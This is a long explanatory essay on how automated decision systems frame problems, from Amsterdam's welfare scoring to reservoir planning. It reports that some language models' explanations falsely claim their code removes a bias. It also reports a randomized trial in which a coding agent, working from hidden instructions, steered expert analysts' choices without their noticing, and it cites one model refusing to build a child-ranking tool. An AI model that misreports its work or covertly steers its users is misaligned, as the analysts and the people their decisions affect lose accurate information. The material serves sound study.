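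Evidence can also help show what a disagreement is about. If benefit recipients objected to welfare AI only because it makes mistakes, a good appeals process should win many of them over. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study in which a hypothetical right of appeal increased recipients' trust only slightly and did not change their basic rejection of such systems. Answers to a hypothetical question are weak evidence of how people would react to a real appeals process, but they suggest that better error correction would not have satisfied Amsterdam's Participation Council.

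When the facts are clear and people still want different things, somebody has to decide in a way the losing side can accept as legitimate. LaCroix discusses a proposal that people who disagree about values might still agree on a fair procedure for choosing between them. LaCroix accepts that this can reduce conflict over who decides, but points out that the chosen objective may still be a poor proxy and that people with more expertise or power will tend to dominate the procedure. Both limits matter, but neither justifies leaving the choice to the engineers, whose objective could be just as poor a proxy.

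By this standard, Amsterdam made its decision badly, although it consulted widely. The Participation Council could advise but had no veto, and the city dissolved it in 2024. Elected councillors learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to start, after years of development. One councillor, Elisabeth IJmker, felt that the city was informing them rather than asking for their vote. An earlier vote could have settled whether to score every applicant at all, before the city spent half a million euros on how to do so fairly.

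England's regulator made its next choice more openly. In December 2020, while the government still planned to hold exams the following summer, Ofqual's acting head wrote in *Letter from Dame Glenys Stacey to Rt Hon Gavin Williamson CBE MP* (Stacey, 2020) that Ofqual would put public confidence ahead of its better-known duty to secure standards. She also wrote that, as a result, pupils in 2021 would not need to know as much as those in 2019 to get the same grade. Anyone who disagreed with this priority could see it and argue against it before the exams.

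## Can AI models frame the problem themselves, and do experts check them?

If an analyst asks an AI model to write prediction software without specifying exactly what to predict, the model picks the target. The analyst may then settle a question as important as Ofqual's without noticing. Several experiments published in 2026 tested how well large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding assistants, formulate such problems, and how much the experts who work with them rely on their own judgement.

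### Predicting the wrong risk

Zhang and Coston gave 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic a task with a known trap, decision dependency, which means that earlier decisions partly caused the outcomes in the records. They chose it over other problems, such as a poor proxy, because it has a concrete remedy that a reader can look for in the code.

One version of the task concerned calls to a child-welfare hotline. The request was for code to predict whether someone would refer the child again within six months, and the predictions were to inform future screening. It came with ten example records and a list of variables. According to the list, families received counselling, home visits and other services after workers screened them in. As in Allegheny County, the right target was the risk if nobody investigates, not the risk under past practice. The two risks differed because, in the synthetic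 records behind the task, an investigation lowered the average risk of another referral from 30 to 10 per cent.

The other two settings had the same structure. In health care, the right target was a patient's expected medical costs without a care-management programme. In employment, it was a jobseeker's expected earnings without a training programme.

Zhang and Coston used seven levels of guidance and four datasets, two of them for child welfare. They sent each request to each model 30 times, for a total of 9,240 responses. They tested six older models in August 2026 and five newer ones in late September. They counted code as correct if it trained only on people who had received no intervention, or if it trained on everyone with the decision as an input and then set that input to "no intervention" when predicting. They also accepted code that trained on people who had received no intervention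 and gave more weight to those whose characteristics usually led to one.

The table gives the share of responses with correct code. The first figure in each cell is for the older models and the second for the newer ones.

| Guidance in the request | Child welfare | Health care | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% / 23% | 0% / 2% | 20% / 78% |
| How the decision affects outcomes, in plain words | 51% / 100% | 57% / 99% | 51% / 99% |
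| The same, plus a full definition of the target | 68% / 100% | 72% / 99% | 78% / 100% |
| Target in formal notation, with the key assumption | 93% / 100% | 96% / 100% | 99% / 100% |
| Instruction to train only on untreated people | 99% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |

The newer models differed widely when they had no guidance. In child welfare, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote correct code 24 times out of 30, Claude Fable 5.1 seven times and GPT-6 Sol three times. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never did. The employment results may overstate the models' ability, because the data came from a job-training experiment that causal inference researchers have studied for decades. Zhang and Coston suspect that the models' training data included this literature.

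The low rate in health care probably matters less than it seems. Only 0.9 per cent of the patients in the data had enrolled in the programme, so for most kinds of patient the recorded costs are close to what they would have been without it. A more serious problem is that even the correct code here predicts cost, the proxy that led American hospitals to underestimate the needs of Black patients. The request specified cost, and the scoring did not penalize models for using it. In a small separate check of older models, Claude Opus linked cost to unequal access to care in 6 of 30 responses and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 4 of 30. Two other OpenAI models did not make the link in any of 60 responses.

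Given only a few sentences of context, the newer models wrote correct code in 448 of 450 responses. With the same context, the older models averaged 51 per cent in child welfare, but their results varied widely. GPT-5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 were right in 89 of 90 responses, while three smaller or weaker models were right in only 2 of 90.

But the context revealed much of the answer. It included the facts that screening might have protective effects and that the finished tool should not ask for the screening decision, because workers would make it afterwards. The newer models can evidently apply the method when someone points to the reason for it. But an analyst who can write those hints already understands most of the problem, and one who has never heard of decision dependency is unlikely to supply them.

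One could object that the models did as they were told, since the unguided request asked for a prediction of re-referral. Kimball's statistician could have defended the reprint on truncated distributions the same way. The study had no human analysts for comparison, so it does not show that people would have done better. Each request was also a single message, with no room for the follow-up questions a good consultant would ask.

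### When the explanation and the code disagree

Without guidance, the newer models often described the problem in their explanations but wrote code that did not address it. This happened in 57 per cent of child-welfare responses, 40 per cent of health-care responses and 14 per cent of employment responses.

Many of these responses included a clear warning that the predictions did not represent outcomes without the intervention. The warning appeared in all 21 employment cases and 63 of the 86 child-welfare cases, but in only 25 of the 60 health-care cases. In one response, the warning was that the code predicted earnings "under the historical mix of enrollment and non-enrollment". An analyst who reads this can ask for a different model, but one who runs the code without reading it will rank people by the wrong quantity.

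Some of the older models' responses contained false claims. In one child-welfare response, the ranking would, according to the text, reflect the risk if workers did not screen the case in, but the code trained the model on all the calls. Such misleading claims appeared in 3.8 per cent of the older models' responses without guidance and in 8.1 per cent of those with plain-language context. The context included the right wording for the target, and some responses repeated it without changing the method. The newer models produced only 2 misleading claims in 1,350 responses with context.

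Giving the models the exact procedure also had a drawback. When told to train only on untreated people, nearly all of them did, but the older models stated an assumption behind the method in only 2.4 per cent of responses and the newer ones in 21 per cent. The method fails if workers acted on information missing from the records, and an analyst who relied on the response would usually not have learned this.

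Asking a model how sure it is may not help much. Zhang and Coston asked the older models how confident they were that their own child-welfare code avoided the distortion, once as a percentage and once as a choice of categories. Both formats let the model answer that its code included no attempt to avoid the distortion. In 331 of 1,260 cases, the model gave that answer to the percentage question but chose a confidence category for the same code. The two questions differed slightly in wording, which may explain part of the inconsistency.

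In a few responses, the AI questioned the task itself. GPT-5.6 Sol declined 43 times to build a tool that ranked individual children, and instead offered analyses of whole groups. None of the newer models declined the same request. Zhang and Coston left these refusals out of their success rates because the responses contained no individual predictions to judge. Amsterdam's Participation Council had made a similar objection to scoring welfare applicants.

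The figures for code are more reliable than those for explanations. Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models tested, scored all the responses. It agreed with one of the researchers about the code in 104 of 105 cases in the main sample of newer models' responses, but less often about what the explanations acknowledged or claimed. Nobody ran the code, and real agency records might have produced different results. The study also covers only one kind of framing error, which has a standard remedy. There is no standard method for choosing a better proxy than cost or deciding whether to rank people at all.

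### Optimization models from a written description

Language models can also write the whole optimization problem. Traditionally, a manager describes the task, specialists interpret it, an operations researcher turns it into mathematics, and a programmer writes code for a solver, the software that finds the optimum. This takes time and scarce expertise, and even a small change in the rules may mean redoing much of the work. A language model can turn the description into mathematics and code in one step. Some systems divide the work among several AI agents, and others use a model trained for it.

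Suppose a charity delivers hot meals with two vans and asks for routes that are "as short as possible". The language model first defines the choices, such as which van visits each address and in what order. It then writes constraints, for example that a van must visit every address once. Finally, it needs an objective, and the request allows at least two. With d₁ and d₂ as the lengths of the two routes in minutes, it could write either of these:

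- minimize d₁ + d₂, the total driving time
- minimize z, subject to d₁ ≤ z and d₂ ≤ z, which makes the longer route as short as possible

If the charity can choose between two routes of 20 and 60 minutes and two routes of 45 minutes each, the first objective selects the 20 and 60, because they total 80 minutes instead of 90. If meals go cold after 50 minutes, the people at the end of the long route get cold food, and the solver will still correctly label the plan optimal.

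In *OptArgus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), experts in operations research catalogued 83 types of error that language models make in this work: 18 in the objective, 18 in the variables, 31 in the constraints and 16 in the code. A wrong sign can make the solver maximize a cost it should minimize. A variable that should be a whole number, such as a number of buses, may allow fractions. A rule that requires exactly two of something may become "at most two", or the code may omit a rule that is in the mathematical model.

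Researchers usually test these systems by checking whether the solver's optimal value matches a reference answer, which can miss serious errors. For example, a hospital may require at least four nurses on every night shift, and an AI-written model may leave this rule out. If the test week has enough patients to need five nurses every night, the missing rule makes no difference and the answer matches. But in a week when patients need only three, the software will schedule three. Li and colleagues found that, for some language models, up to 31.1 per cent of the outputs with the right optimal value still contained an error.

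Under their own stricter standard, an output is correct if the mathematical model faithfully represents the description and the solver code faithfully carries out the model. They built a set of AI auditors that specialize in different parts of the output. Together, these auditors found more errors in real outputs than a single auditor did and raised fewer false alarms on correct outputs.

Neither condition tests whether P describes the right problem. Most benchmarks in this field also pair problem statements with reference answers or formulations, which assumes that the statements are correct and complete. That is reasonable for testing translation, but it means the benchmarks can't detect framing errors in the statements. If a model had been given the instruction "reduce bus count" from the Louisville planning document and had minimized the number of buses, it would have passed.

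A second AI model that checks the first may not catch an ambiguity either. If both take "as short as possible" to mean total driving time, the check will pass even though that is the wrong objective for the charity. Their agreement would be better evidence if the checker had information that the first model lacked, such as how long the meals stay hot.

### Contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs

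Often a person makes the framing error in the instructions, and the AI model carries it out. In early 2025, an engineer from the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, wrote an AI tool to look for contracts to cancel at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals and clinics for veterans. In June, ProPublica reported that the tool had labelled more than 2,000 contracts "munchable". The engineer had instructed the language model to spare contracts that directly supported patient care and to flag, among others, those for services that the department's own staff could easily provide.

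Some of the faults were ordinary errors of data and prediction. The tool gave the model only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract, and the tool listed more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. A newer model that read every page could have fixed both problems.

Even then, a contract does not show whether the department has staff with the right skills, what their time would cost, or what would happen to patients if the service stopped. The question in the prompt sorted contracts by how close they seemed to patient care, but a manager deciding what to cancel needs to compare the savings with the consequences. ProPublica found at least two dozen flagged contracts that the department had since cancelled, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing machine used in cancer research. This does not prove the label caused the cancellations,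 and the department said its staff reviewed contracts before ending them. Such a review protects patients less if staff only check the model's answer and do not consider whether the prompt asked the right question.

### Fifty analysts and a hidden coin flip

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a common assumption that the AI agent writes code and runs the numbers, while the expert decides what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence. The full paper, *Who’s Aligned to Whom* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026), reports a randomized trial that tested this assumption with 50 analysts experienced in estimating cause and effect.

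Each analyst spent about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, evaluating an advisory service for a fictional farming cooperative. About 40 per cent of the members had joined the service, and the board would expand it if it raised productivity by roughly 3 to 4 per cent. The board had not defined productivity. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, reproduces the options the analysts faced:

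| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Crop yield per unit of operating cost |
| Method of comparison | Change over time, joiners against others | Levels, with statistical adjustment |
| Farms to assess | Those that joined | All members |
| Weighting | Every farm equally | By production |
| Recommendation | Expand the service | End it |

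The first four are choices of problem formulation, and experts could defend either side of each. These choices can also decide the outcome. If the advice leads farms to spend 8 per cent more and raises yield per hectare by 5 per cent, that rise clears the board's threshold, but yield per dollar falls by nearly 3 per cent.

For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to make an honest case for that option, not to falsify data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts did not know about the coin flips.

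Zhang and Coston found that analysts chose the agent's assigned option 86 per cent of the time on the four decisions about method. The rate would have been about 50 per cent if the agent had had no influence. On the measure of productivity, the rate was 92 per cent. Analysts who had already taken a side before the agent disagreed with them switched 60 per cent of the time.

The agent's lean on the final recommendation had a weaker effect, raising the chance that an analyst would choose the favoured option by 17 percentage points. With only 50 people, this could be chance (p = 0.069). The agent may not have needed to influence the recommendation directly, because the earlier choices of measure and method had largely determined the estimate that the analysts based their advice on. In an analysis not planned in advance, the agent's leans on the four earlier decisions alone correctly predicted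 82 per cent of the recommendations to expand or end the service, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common recommendation.

### What the analysts thought had happened

Afterwards, the analysts recalled most of their decisions accurately, and 52 per cent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77 per cent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, adds that nobody suspected the agent's views had been assigned. Analysts who followed the agent every time were as confident in their recommendation as the others.

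The order of events helps explain this. In 77 per cent of the decisions, the agent made its suggestion before the analyst had taken a position. In 39 per cent, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Many analysts probably had not formed an opinion, so the agent's suggestion became their starting point.

Alex Imas of Google DeepMind compared the result to subliminal manipulation, according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese news report. That comparison goes too far, because the agent gave its reasons openly and the analysts could have asked for the opposing arguments. But the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose differently. Turner, who writes about data science, more usefully concludes that an analysis can look sound while depending heavily on judgement calls its author barely considered. A reviewer who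 looks only for mistakes will not find these choices, because neither option is a mistake.

The trial shows that an expert's signature is weak evidence that the expert weighed the alternatives. It does not show that experts accept bad framings, because both options were always defensible and going along with the agent led nobody into an error. An analyst might reasonably save effort on a close call but still resist a plainly unsuitable measure.

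There may also have been good reasons to trust the agent. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese report, also gives results for 11 people who chose to do the task without AI. Of their analyses, 55 per cent (about six of 11) had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6 per cent (about three of 50) of those done with the agent. The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap in flaws, but the comparison was not randomized, and the people who turned down the agent may have differed in skill or effort.

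If the agent did prevent errors, organizations have a reason to use it, but that benefit makes analysts' deference to it harder to address. An analyst who repeatedly sees the agent write correct code learns to trust it, and may then trust its choice of what to measure, though correct code is no evidence of good judgement about that. Greater expertise did not clearly protect against this. According to IT之家, research experience, education, self-rated skill and trust in AI each had no reliable effect on how far the analysts followed the agent.

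The trial used one task with synthetic data, and the analysts knew the methods but not farming. Someone who had worked with the cooperative for years might have had firmer views about yield and cost. Nearly a third of the participants had at most two years' experience in analysis. The researchers registered their plan only after the first 17 people had started, so the registration is a weaker safeguard than usual. However, an effect of this size does not depend on small choices in the analysis.

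The instruction to favour one side was also artificial, since agents aren't normally assigned a side by coin flip. But an agent may have leanings of its own. Without assigned views, the agent chose the same five options in 91 per cent of runs. The coin flips in the trial steered different analysts towards different sides, whereas if a hundred agencies used the same agent, most of them might receive the same advice about what to measure, and their agreement could look like independent confirmation.

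### Do many AI analysts reach the same conclusion?

Social scientists study this kind of dependence by giving several teams the same data and question and comparing their answers. Human teams often disagree because each chooses its own measures, methods and records. Researchers have repeated such studies with AI agents, with mixed results.

Martin Bertran, Riccardo Fogliato and Zhiwei Steven Wu ran a study in 2026 called *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*. As Zhang and Coston summarize it, AI analysts working without supervision reached different estimates and conclusions, even though they had the same data, hypothesis and definition of the quantity to estimate. Changing the underlying model, or the type of analyst the prompt told it to be, shifted the range of conclusions. The differences remained among analyses that passed a check of their methods, so careless work does not fully explain them.

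*Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research* (2026) found much less movement. It had two coding agents analyse whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question many human teams had already studied. Researchers' own views on immigration had been a major source of differences among the human teams' results. When the prompt gave the agents an anti-immigration view, their average estimate moved only from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations, a difference too small to detect. The agents changed some of their method choices, but not in the pattern that had tilted the human results.

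This makes the agents look less partisan than people, but the comparison is uneven. The human researchers held their views before the original study, which recorded them in advance, whereas the agents were only given an opinion in a prompt. The result also does not contradict Bertran and his co-authors, who used a different task and varied both the model and the role. A stated opinion may have little effect on an agent that still responds strongly to other parts of its instructions.

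When an AI model's answers vary between runs, a public agency can see that the conclusion depends on choices somebody should examine. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote correct code for the unguided child-welfare request in 7 of 30 attempts, so an agency that asked several times would probably have received risk models with different targets and might have asked why. All 30 of GPT-6 Astra's attempts failed to estimate the risk to a child if there were no investigation, so an agency that trusted agreement between runs would have accepted the wrong target.

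## How can a wrong framing be found before a system is used?

A framing error is easiest to fix before anyone builds the system, but at that stage there are no bad results to reveal it. Adams and Hester argue that the most common source of these errors is accepting the problem as the client reports it. They want analysts to work like doctors, who listen to a patient's symptoms but run tests before accepting the patient's diagnosis. They give no count to show that this source is the most common, but the AI models that predicted the wrong child-welfare risk made this mistake by taking the request literally.

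### Bringing assumptions into the open

Richard Mason, Ian Mitroff and James Emshoff developed a procedure for questioning a plan through the things it takes for granted. Cambridge IfM's *Strategic Assumptions Surfacing and Testing*, a guide from the university's Institute for Manufacturing, describes five phases:

1. The organizer forms groups of six to eight people. Members of each group should get on well, but the groups should differ as much as possible in what they know and how they see the problem.
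2. Each group meets separately and lists the assumptions behind its view, often by going through everyone who has a stake in the outcome.
3. The group asks whether it would matter if the opposite of each assumption were true. It drops the assumptions for which the answer is no, and rates the rest for importance and certainty.
4. The groups present their lists to each other, at first taking only questions of clarification. They then debate the combined list, keep what they agree on and try to modify the rest.
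5. Any assumption still in dispute becomes a question to investigate. When the new information arrives, the groups hold a final debate and choose a policy.

Louisville's bus plan assumed that the district could cut the number of buses and still improve pupils' journeys. That assumption was important and far from certain, so it was worth investigating. The transport coordinators, who found problems as soon as they saw the routes, were obvious people to consult. This is easy to see in hindsight, and nobody knows whether district leaders would have listened.

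*Problem Management* (Kilmann, 1979) describes a further step that is especially useful for framing errors. People take the assumptions that are both important and uncertain, write down the opposite of each, and work out what the problem would be if the opposites were true. In Louisville, the opposite assumption is that fewer buses mean worse journeys, because each bus has to serve more schools. The problem then becomes how to give pupils acceptable journeys with about 550 drivers. The possible solutions now include some that a routing program cannot choose, such as delaying the new school choice plan.

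Kilmann illustrates the value of a second definition of a problem with a story adapted from Russell Ackoff, an operations researcher. Students in a university building complained about waiting for the lifts. Engineers proposed adding lifts or making them faster, both of which were very expensive. A staff member with a background in psychology suggested that the students were bored, and proposed putting mirrors or display cases in the hallways. This cost much less, and complaints fell. Kilmann counts that as solving the problem, but complaints are also a proxy. The mirrors did not shorten the wait, so students whom the lifts had made late for class would still be late.

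The choice of groups affects what the exercise can find. If a hospital puts nurses, doctors and administrators in separate groups, it will probably hear strong differences, but each group may refuse to change its position. Random groups are quick to form, but they may all contain the same mix of views and have little to debate with one another. Kilmann also recommends including people whom the solution will affect, bringing them in from outside the organization if necessary. Much may also depend on who runs the meeting, since Volkema (1997) observes that new team leaders often rush problem formulation or take it for granted.

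The evidence for assumption surfacing is thin. Kilmann's *Assumptional Analysis* describes a nine-hour workshop with twenty specialists in organizational change, split into groups for human resources, organizational design and organizational development. Each group turned out to assume that the other two had already done their work. A human resources expert matching people to jobs, for example, assumed that the departments were well designed and that staff trusted each other. Representatives of the three groups concluded that organizations need all three specialties all of the time.

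That is a good example of exposing a hidden assumption, but the conclusion was also convenient for the participants, who were consultants. Kilmann was convinced that the workshop had changed how they thought, but admitted having no "traditional scientific results" to support this. Nobody checked whether their later clients did any better.

### Arguing against the plan

Researchers have studied two simpler forms of structured disagreement much more closely. In devil's advocacy, a person or group attacks a plan without having to propose another. In dialectical inquiry, one side presents the plan and its assumptions, the other presents a rival plan based on opposing assumptions, and the decision-makers hear both before choosing their own assumptions.

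Mason (1969), in *A Dialectical Approach to Strategic Planning*, gave a reason to prefer dialectical inquiry to a devil's advocate. A good planning technique should expose the assumptions under a plan and suggest new, more relevant ones, but a devil's advocate can expose assumptions without suggesting replacements. A critic of CarCorp's project could have pointed out that a credit score is not the same as lead quality, and the team might have agreed but carried on because it had no alternative. Mason tried dialectical inquiry on the strategic plan of RMK Abrasives and reported that it revealed assumptions, though this does not show that the company made better decisions.

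*Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (Fjermestad, 2019) reviewed the 52 studies that followed over the next fifty years. Case and field studies in organizations supported dialectical inquiry, while experiments favoured devil's advocacy. The field studies mostly involved practising managers, who had a leader and a real decision to make. The experiments mostly involved students and lacked both. But case studies usually have no comparison group, and some of the best-known ones came from people who had helped develop dialectical inquiry.

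Both techniques seem to work better than simply taking an expert's advice. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, report that past research found this for group performance. Schwenk also pooled the results of earlier experiments in a 1990 meta-analysis. According to De Dreu and Weingart's (2003) summary of it, people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who were not.

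It is harder to say which of the two techniques works better. Much of the research comparing them used a task in which people learn to predict a number from several imperfect clues. Schweiger found signs that the order in which people saw the material affected the results, which raised serious doubts about how earlier experiments had set up both techniques. Some later work was more realistic. *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) studied fast-rising middle managers involved in strategic planning.

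The prediction experiments have a more basic limitation when applied to framing errors, because the experimenter has already chosen the question and it has a known right answer. Such an experiment can show that criticism improves the answer, but not that it helps people notice a wrong question. These techniques have passed tests on outcomes, but most of those tests did not measure whether people noticed a wrong question.

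Disagreement may help more when people actually hold the opposing view than when they are assigned to argue it. De Dreu and Weingart cite an experiment in which teams made better decisions when their members had disagreed before the discussion began. An agency could invite someone who really objects to its plan, as Amsterdam did with its Participation Council, but it would also have to be willing to change the plan in response.

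### Scoring each plan on the measures it ignored

A planner who can simulate the system can check the framing more directly by writing the problem in several ways, optimizing each version, and scoring every resulting plan on the objectives of all the other versions. Quinn, Reed and colleagues (2017) did this in *Rival framings* for the four largest reservoirs in Vietnam's Red River basin.

The reservoirs generate electricity, supply farms and protect Hanoi from floods. These aims conflict because fuller reservoirs produce more power but have less room to catch a flood. In Hanoi, the water level is a minor concern above 6 metres and a serious one above 11.25 metres, and water spills over the dikes at 13.4 metres.

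Quinn and colleagues compared four formulations. One, called Worst Case, was meant to be very cautious, as the agriculture ministry wished, and took its flood damage scale from the national flood committee. On that scale, damage rose gently up to 11.25 metres and very steeply above it. The computer simulated fifty 20-year periods, calculated the average daily damage in each, and searched for operating rules that minimized the worst of the fifty averages.

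A second formulation, Worst First Percentile, used 1,000 simulated single years. Its flood objective was to lower the 100-year flood, the annual peak water level that only one year in a hundred exceeds, and a constraint required that this flood not overtop the dikes. The other two formulations kept this flood measure but used averages for power and water supply, and one of them added the objective of making power production steadier from year to year.

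Because the aims conflict, each formulation produced a set of operating policies instead of a single best one. The researchers ran all the policies through the simulations again and through a new set 100 times as large. The comparison between the two cautious formulations was the most revealing:

| | Worst Case | Worst First Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Flood measure | Average daily damage over 20 years, in the worst of 50 periods | Highest level in a year, exceeded one year in 100 |
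| 100-year flood | Several policies let it overtop the dikes | Policies kept it below the dikes |
| Electricity | High by every formulation's measure | Lower |
| Flood measure in new simulations | Much worse, with policies changing rank | About the same |

The formulation designed to protect Hanoi had in effect favoured electricity generation. Its compromise policy, chosen to balance the three aims, kept the big reservoirs full for power and relied on a smaller one, with 12 per cent of the storage, to catch floods. When the big reservoirs ran out of room, they had to release water quickly, even though the small one still had space. The compromise policy from the other formulation released water steadily as the monsoon built up, so the reservoirs were less likely to run out of space.

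The fault was in the averaging. Suppose a day of moderately high water counts as 1 point of damage and a day of disastrous flooding as 1,000. Over 20 years, a policy that causes 60 moderate days a year and no disasters totals 1,200 points, while a policy that causes one disaster and no other damage totals 1,000. The policy with the disaster therefore has the better average. Taking the worst of fifty such averages doesn't help much, because a disastrous day can still be averaged out within each one. Using a steeper damage scale mostly made the results unstable.

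Re-scoring exposes a wrong framing because optimization sacrifices whatever the objective does not protect. A policy chosen at random might do tolerably on a neglected measure by luck, but an optimized one is likely to do noticeably badly. Re-scoring can also show which of two objectives is safer. Policies that protected Hanoi from the 100-year flood also had low average damage, whereas some policies designed to lower average damage did not protect the city. That makes the highest water level the safer of the two flood objectives.

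Consultation can also miss a wrong framing. Officials had supplied the damage scale and asked for caution, but Quinn and colleagues point out that the Worst Case policies would have seemed acceptable if nobody had tried another formulation. People can state their purpose clearly and approve a formula for it, yet be unable to foresee what an optimizer will do with it.

The comparison doesn't always settle which objective to prefer. In the earlier transit example, maximizing speed and safety alone gives passengers 18 per cent less true value than the best plan for them, but that plan scores 18 per cent below the maximum on speed and safety. Someone still has to decide whether comfort counts. The Red River involves a similar choice within flood protection itself. The policy that was best at preventing very high water let the river rise above 6 metres more often, which keeps the dikes under pressure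 for longer.

A concern that appears in none of the formulations will stay hidden. All four Red River versions measured power, water supply and floods, so none could reveal harm to fish. *Adaptive (re)operations facilitate environmental flow maintenance downstream of multi-purpose reservoirs* (2024) applied the idea to another reservoir, using two framings that gave different priorities to water releases. It included the minimum flow that the river's ecology needs, but somebody had to think of that measure first. Assumption surfacing could suggest such measures and simulation could then test them, though none of these studies tried combining the two.

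This is the best-tested way of finding a bad objective in advance, because it measures what each plan would do rather than what people think of the exercise. But the outcomes are simulated. The Red River model assumed that the climate would stay the same, and nobody has run the reservoirs for decades under each policy to compare. The method can also take a lot of computing time. The researchers used about 2.1 million hours, most of it for the three newer formulations. Many public problems are far smaller, and Erkut and colleagues did essentially the same check when they compared ambulance plans by expected survivors.

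### Questions to answer before building anything

Many agencies have no simulator and may be unsure whether to build a system at all. Researchers have written sets of questions for these agencies to discuss at the start. Ordinary checklists are used to confirm that a team has completed every step before release. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) objects that this takes release for granted, and proposes asking instead whether a predictive model is appropriate in the given setting.

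The protocol has five parts. The agency first describes the decision, the goal, and the decisions that come before and after it. It then considers whether the available data measure what it cares about, whether there is good reason to link each input to the outcome, and whether the people in the data resemble the people it will use the model on. Finally, it weighs these doubts against other considerations, such as efficiency.

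The most useful device is an imaginary oracle that can answer any question about the future. The agency writes down what it would ask the oracle, then compares this question with the outcomes in its records. In child-welfare screening, it might ask whether a child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year. The records show only whether someone called the hotline again or whether the child was later removed from home. People may call about a child who is not being harmed, or fail to call about one who is. The agency then asks for which people the recorded outcome is most likely to differ from the oracle's answer. Poorer families and families of colour are more likely to be reported again at the same level of risk, so a model trained on these records would tend to overstate the danger to their children.

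A hospital that had worked through these questions would have had a good chance of noticing the problem with predicting cost. It would hardly have asked an oracle how much each patient would spend. Asking which patients' costs don't match how ill they are would have led it to the patients who struggle to get care.

However, the oracle can mislead if the question is incomplete. The sample question about harm in the next year leaves out "if nobody investigates", the same omission that led the AI models into error. A later question in the protocol, whether the decision itself affects the outcome, exposes this omission. An agency that wants to rank people by benefit should ask the oracle what would happen to each person with help and without it.

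Liu and colleagues suggest drawing a programme logic model, a diagram that links an organization's resources to its activities, short-term results and final goals. For Wisconsin's early-warning system, the diagram would run from pupils' records to a risk label, a teacher's attention, some form of help, and finally graduation. Anyone filling it in would have had to write down what the help was. Drawing the diagram takes very little effort, but a team can easily fill gaps in it with wishful thinking instead of evidence.

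Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2024) trace many failures of public-sector AI to early choices such as problem formulation in *The Situate AI Guidebook*, which they designed with agency leaders, AI developers, frontline workers and community advocates in the United States. Its questions cover a proposed system's goals and intended use, its social and legal implications, the limits of its data and modelling, and how the organization would govern it. Including frontline workers is important because they often know what the records leave out, such as the fear in a caller's voice. *To AI or Not to AI* (Srinivasan and Laird, 2025) is a similar practical guide that helps US agencies decide whether to go ahead with an AI system.

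These tools are sensible, but the support for them comes from reasoning and from what the people who helped design them said they needed. Coston and colleagues call their questions a skeleton, to be developed in future work with the people who would use them. The guidebook's design process is evidence that it addresses concerns agencies recognize, but not that agencies using it reject more bad projects or choose better targets.

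*Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit to Support Reflective Juxtaposition of Values* (2026) reports a small trial of a related tool, covering participants' behaviour as well as their opinions. Twelve people sketched AI products to support students' well-being or help city residents feel connected. They started from what they thought AI could do. One participant, for example, was drawing a feature that would suggest breaks when it detected stress. The toolkit then prompted them to weigh the values behind their ideas against possible harms, which visibly changed how they developed their concepts. Nobody built the products, so the trial doesn't show whether the changed designs were any better for students or residents.

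### What the law asks

Voluntary questions are easy to skip when senior managers like a project, so assessments required by law might work better. However, these mostly cover a system's effects, and only some require anyone to defend its goal.

Canada comes closest to requiring a justification. As Coston and colleagues note, in 2019 it made an algorithmic impact assessment compulsory for government agencies that use an algorithm. Under its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a federal department fills in a questionnaire before the system goes into use, including why it wants to automate the decision and whether it considered alternatives. But the score from these answers, which determines the safeguards, mainly reflects how serious the effects could be and what the department has done to limit them. A department can therefore give a weak reason for a low-impact system and still go ahead.

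In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which requires federal agencies to assess "high-impact" uses of AI before deploying them. Each assessment must state the system's intended purpose and expected benefit, with supporting measurements or analysis. But the agency chooses how to measure the benefit, so it could choose a poor proxy and satisfy the requirement by reporting excellent results on that proxy. The memorandum also does not bind the school districts, county agencies and private hospitals behind most of the American cases described earlier.

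British practice relies more on guidance. In 2022 Coston and colleagues found that the UK government's Data Ethics Framework included questions for teams about user needs and unintended consequences, but none about central validity problems such as proxy outcomes. That criticism may be out of date, since the Government Analysis Function's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) guidance, best practice and standards* lists a new framework published in late 2025.

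Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires public bodies, and some private ones, to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most kinds of high-risk system, including those that help decide who gets welfare. The requirement was originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for such systems, to December 2027 at the latest. The assessment must cover how and how often the organization will use the system, whom it is likely to affect, the specific risks of harm, the arrangements for human oversight, and what the organization will do if the risks materialize. The organization must describe its use "in line with" the system's intended purpose, but does not have to show that the purpose is a good one. A program that plans school bus routes would probably not count as high-risk.

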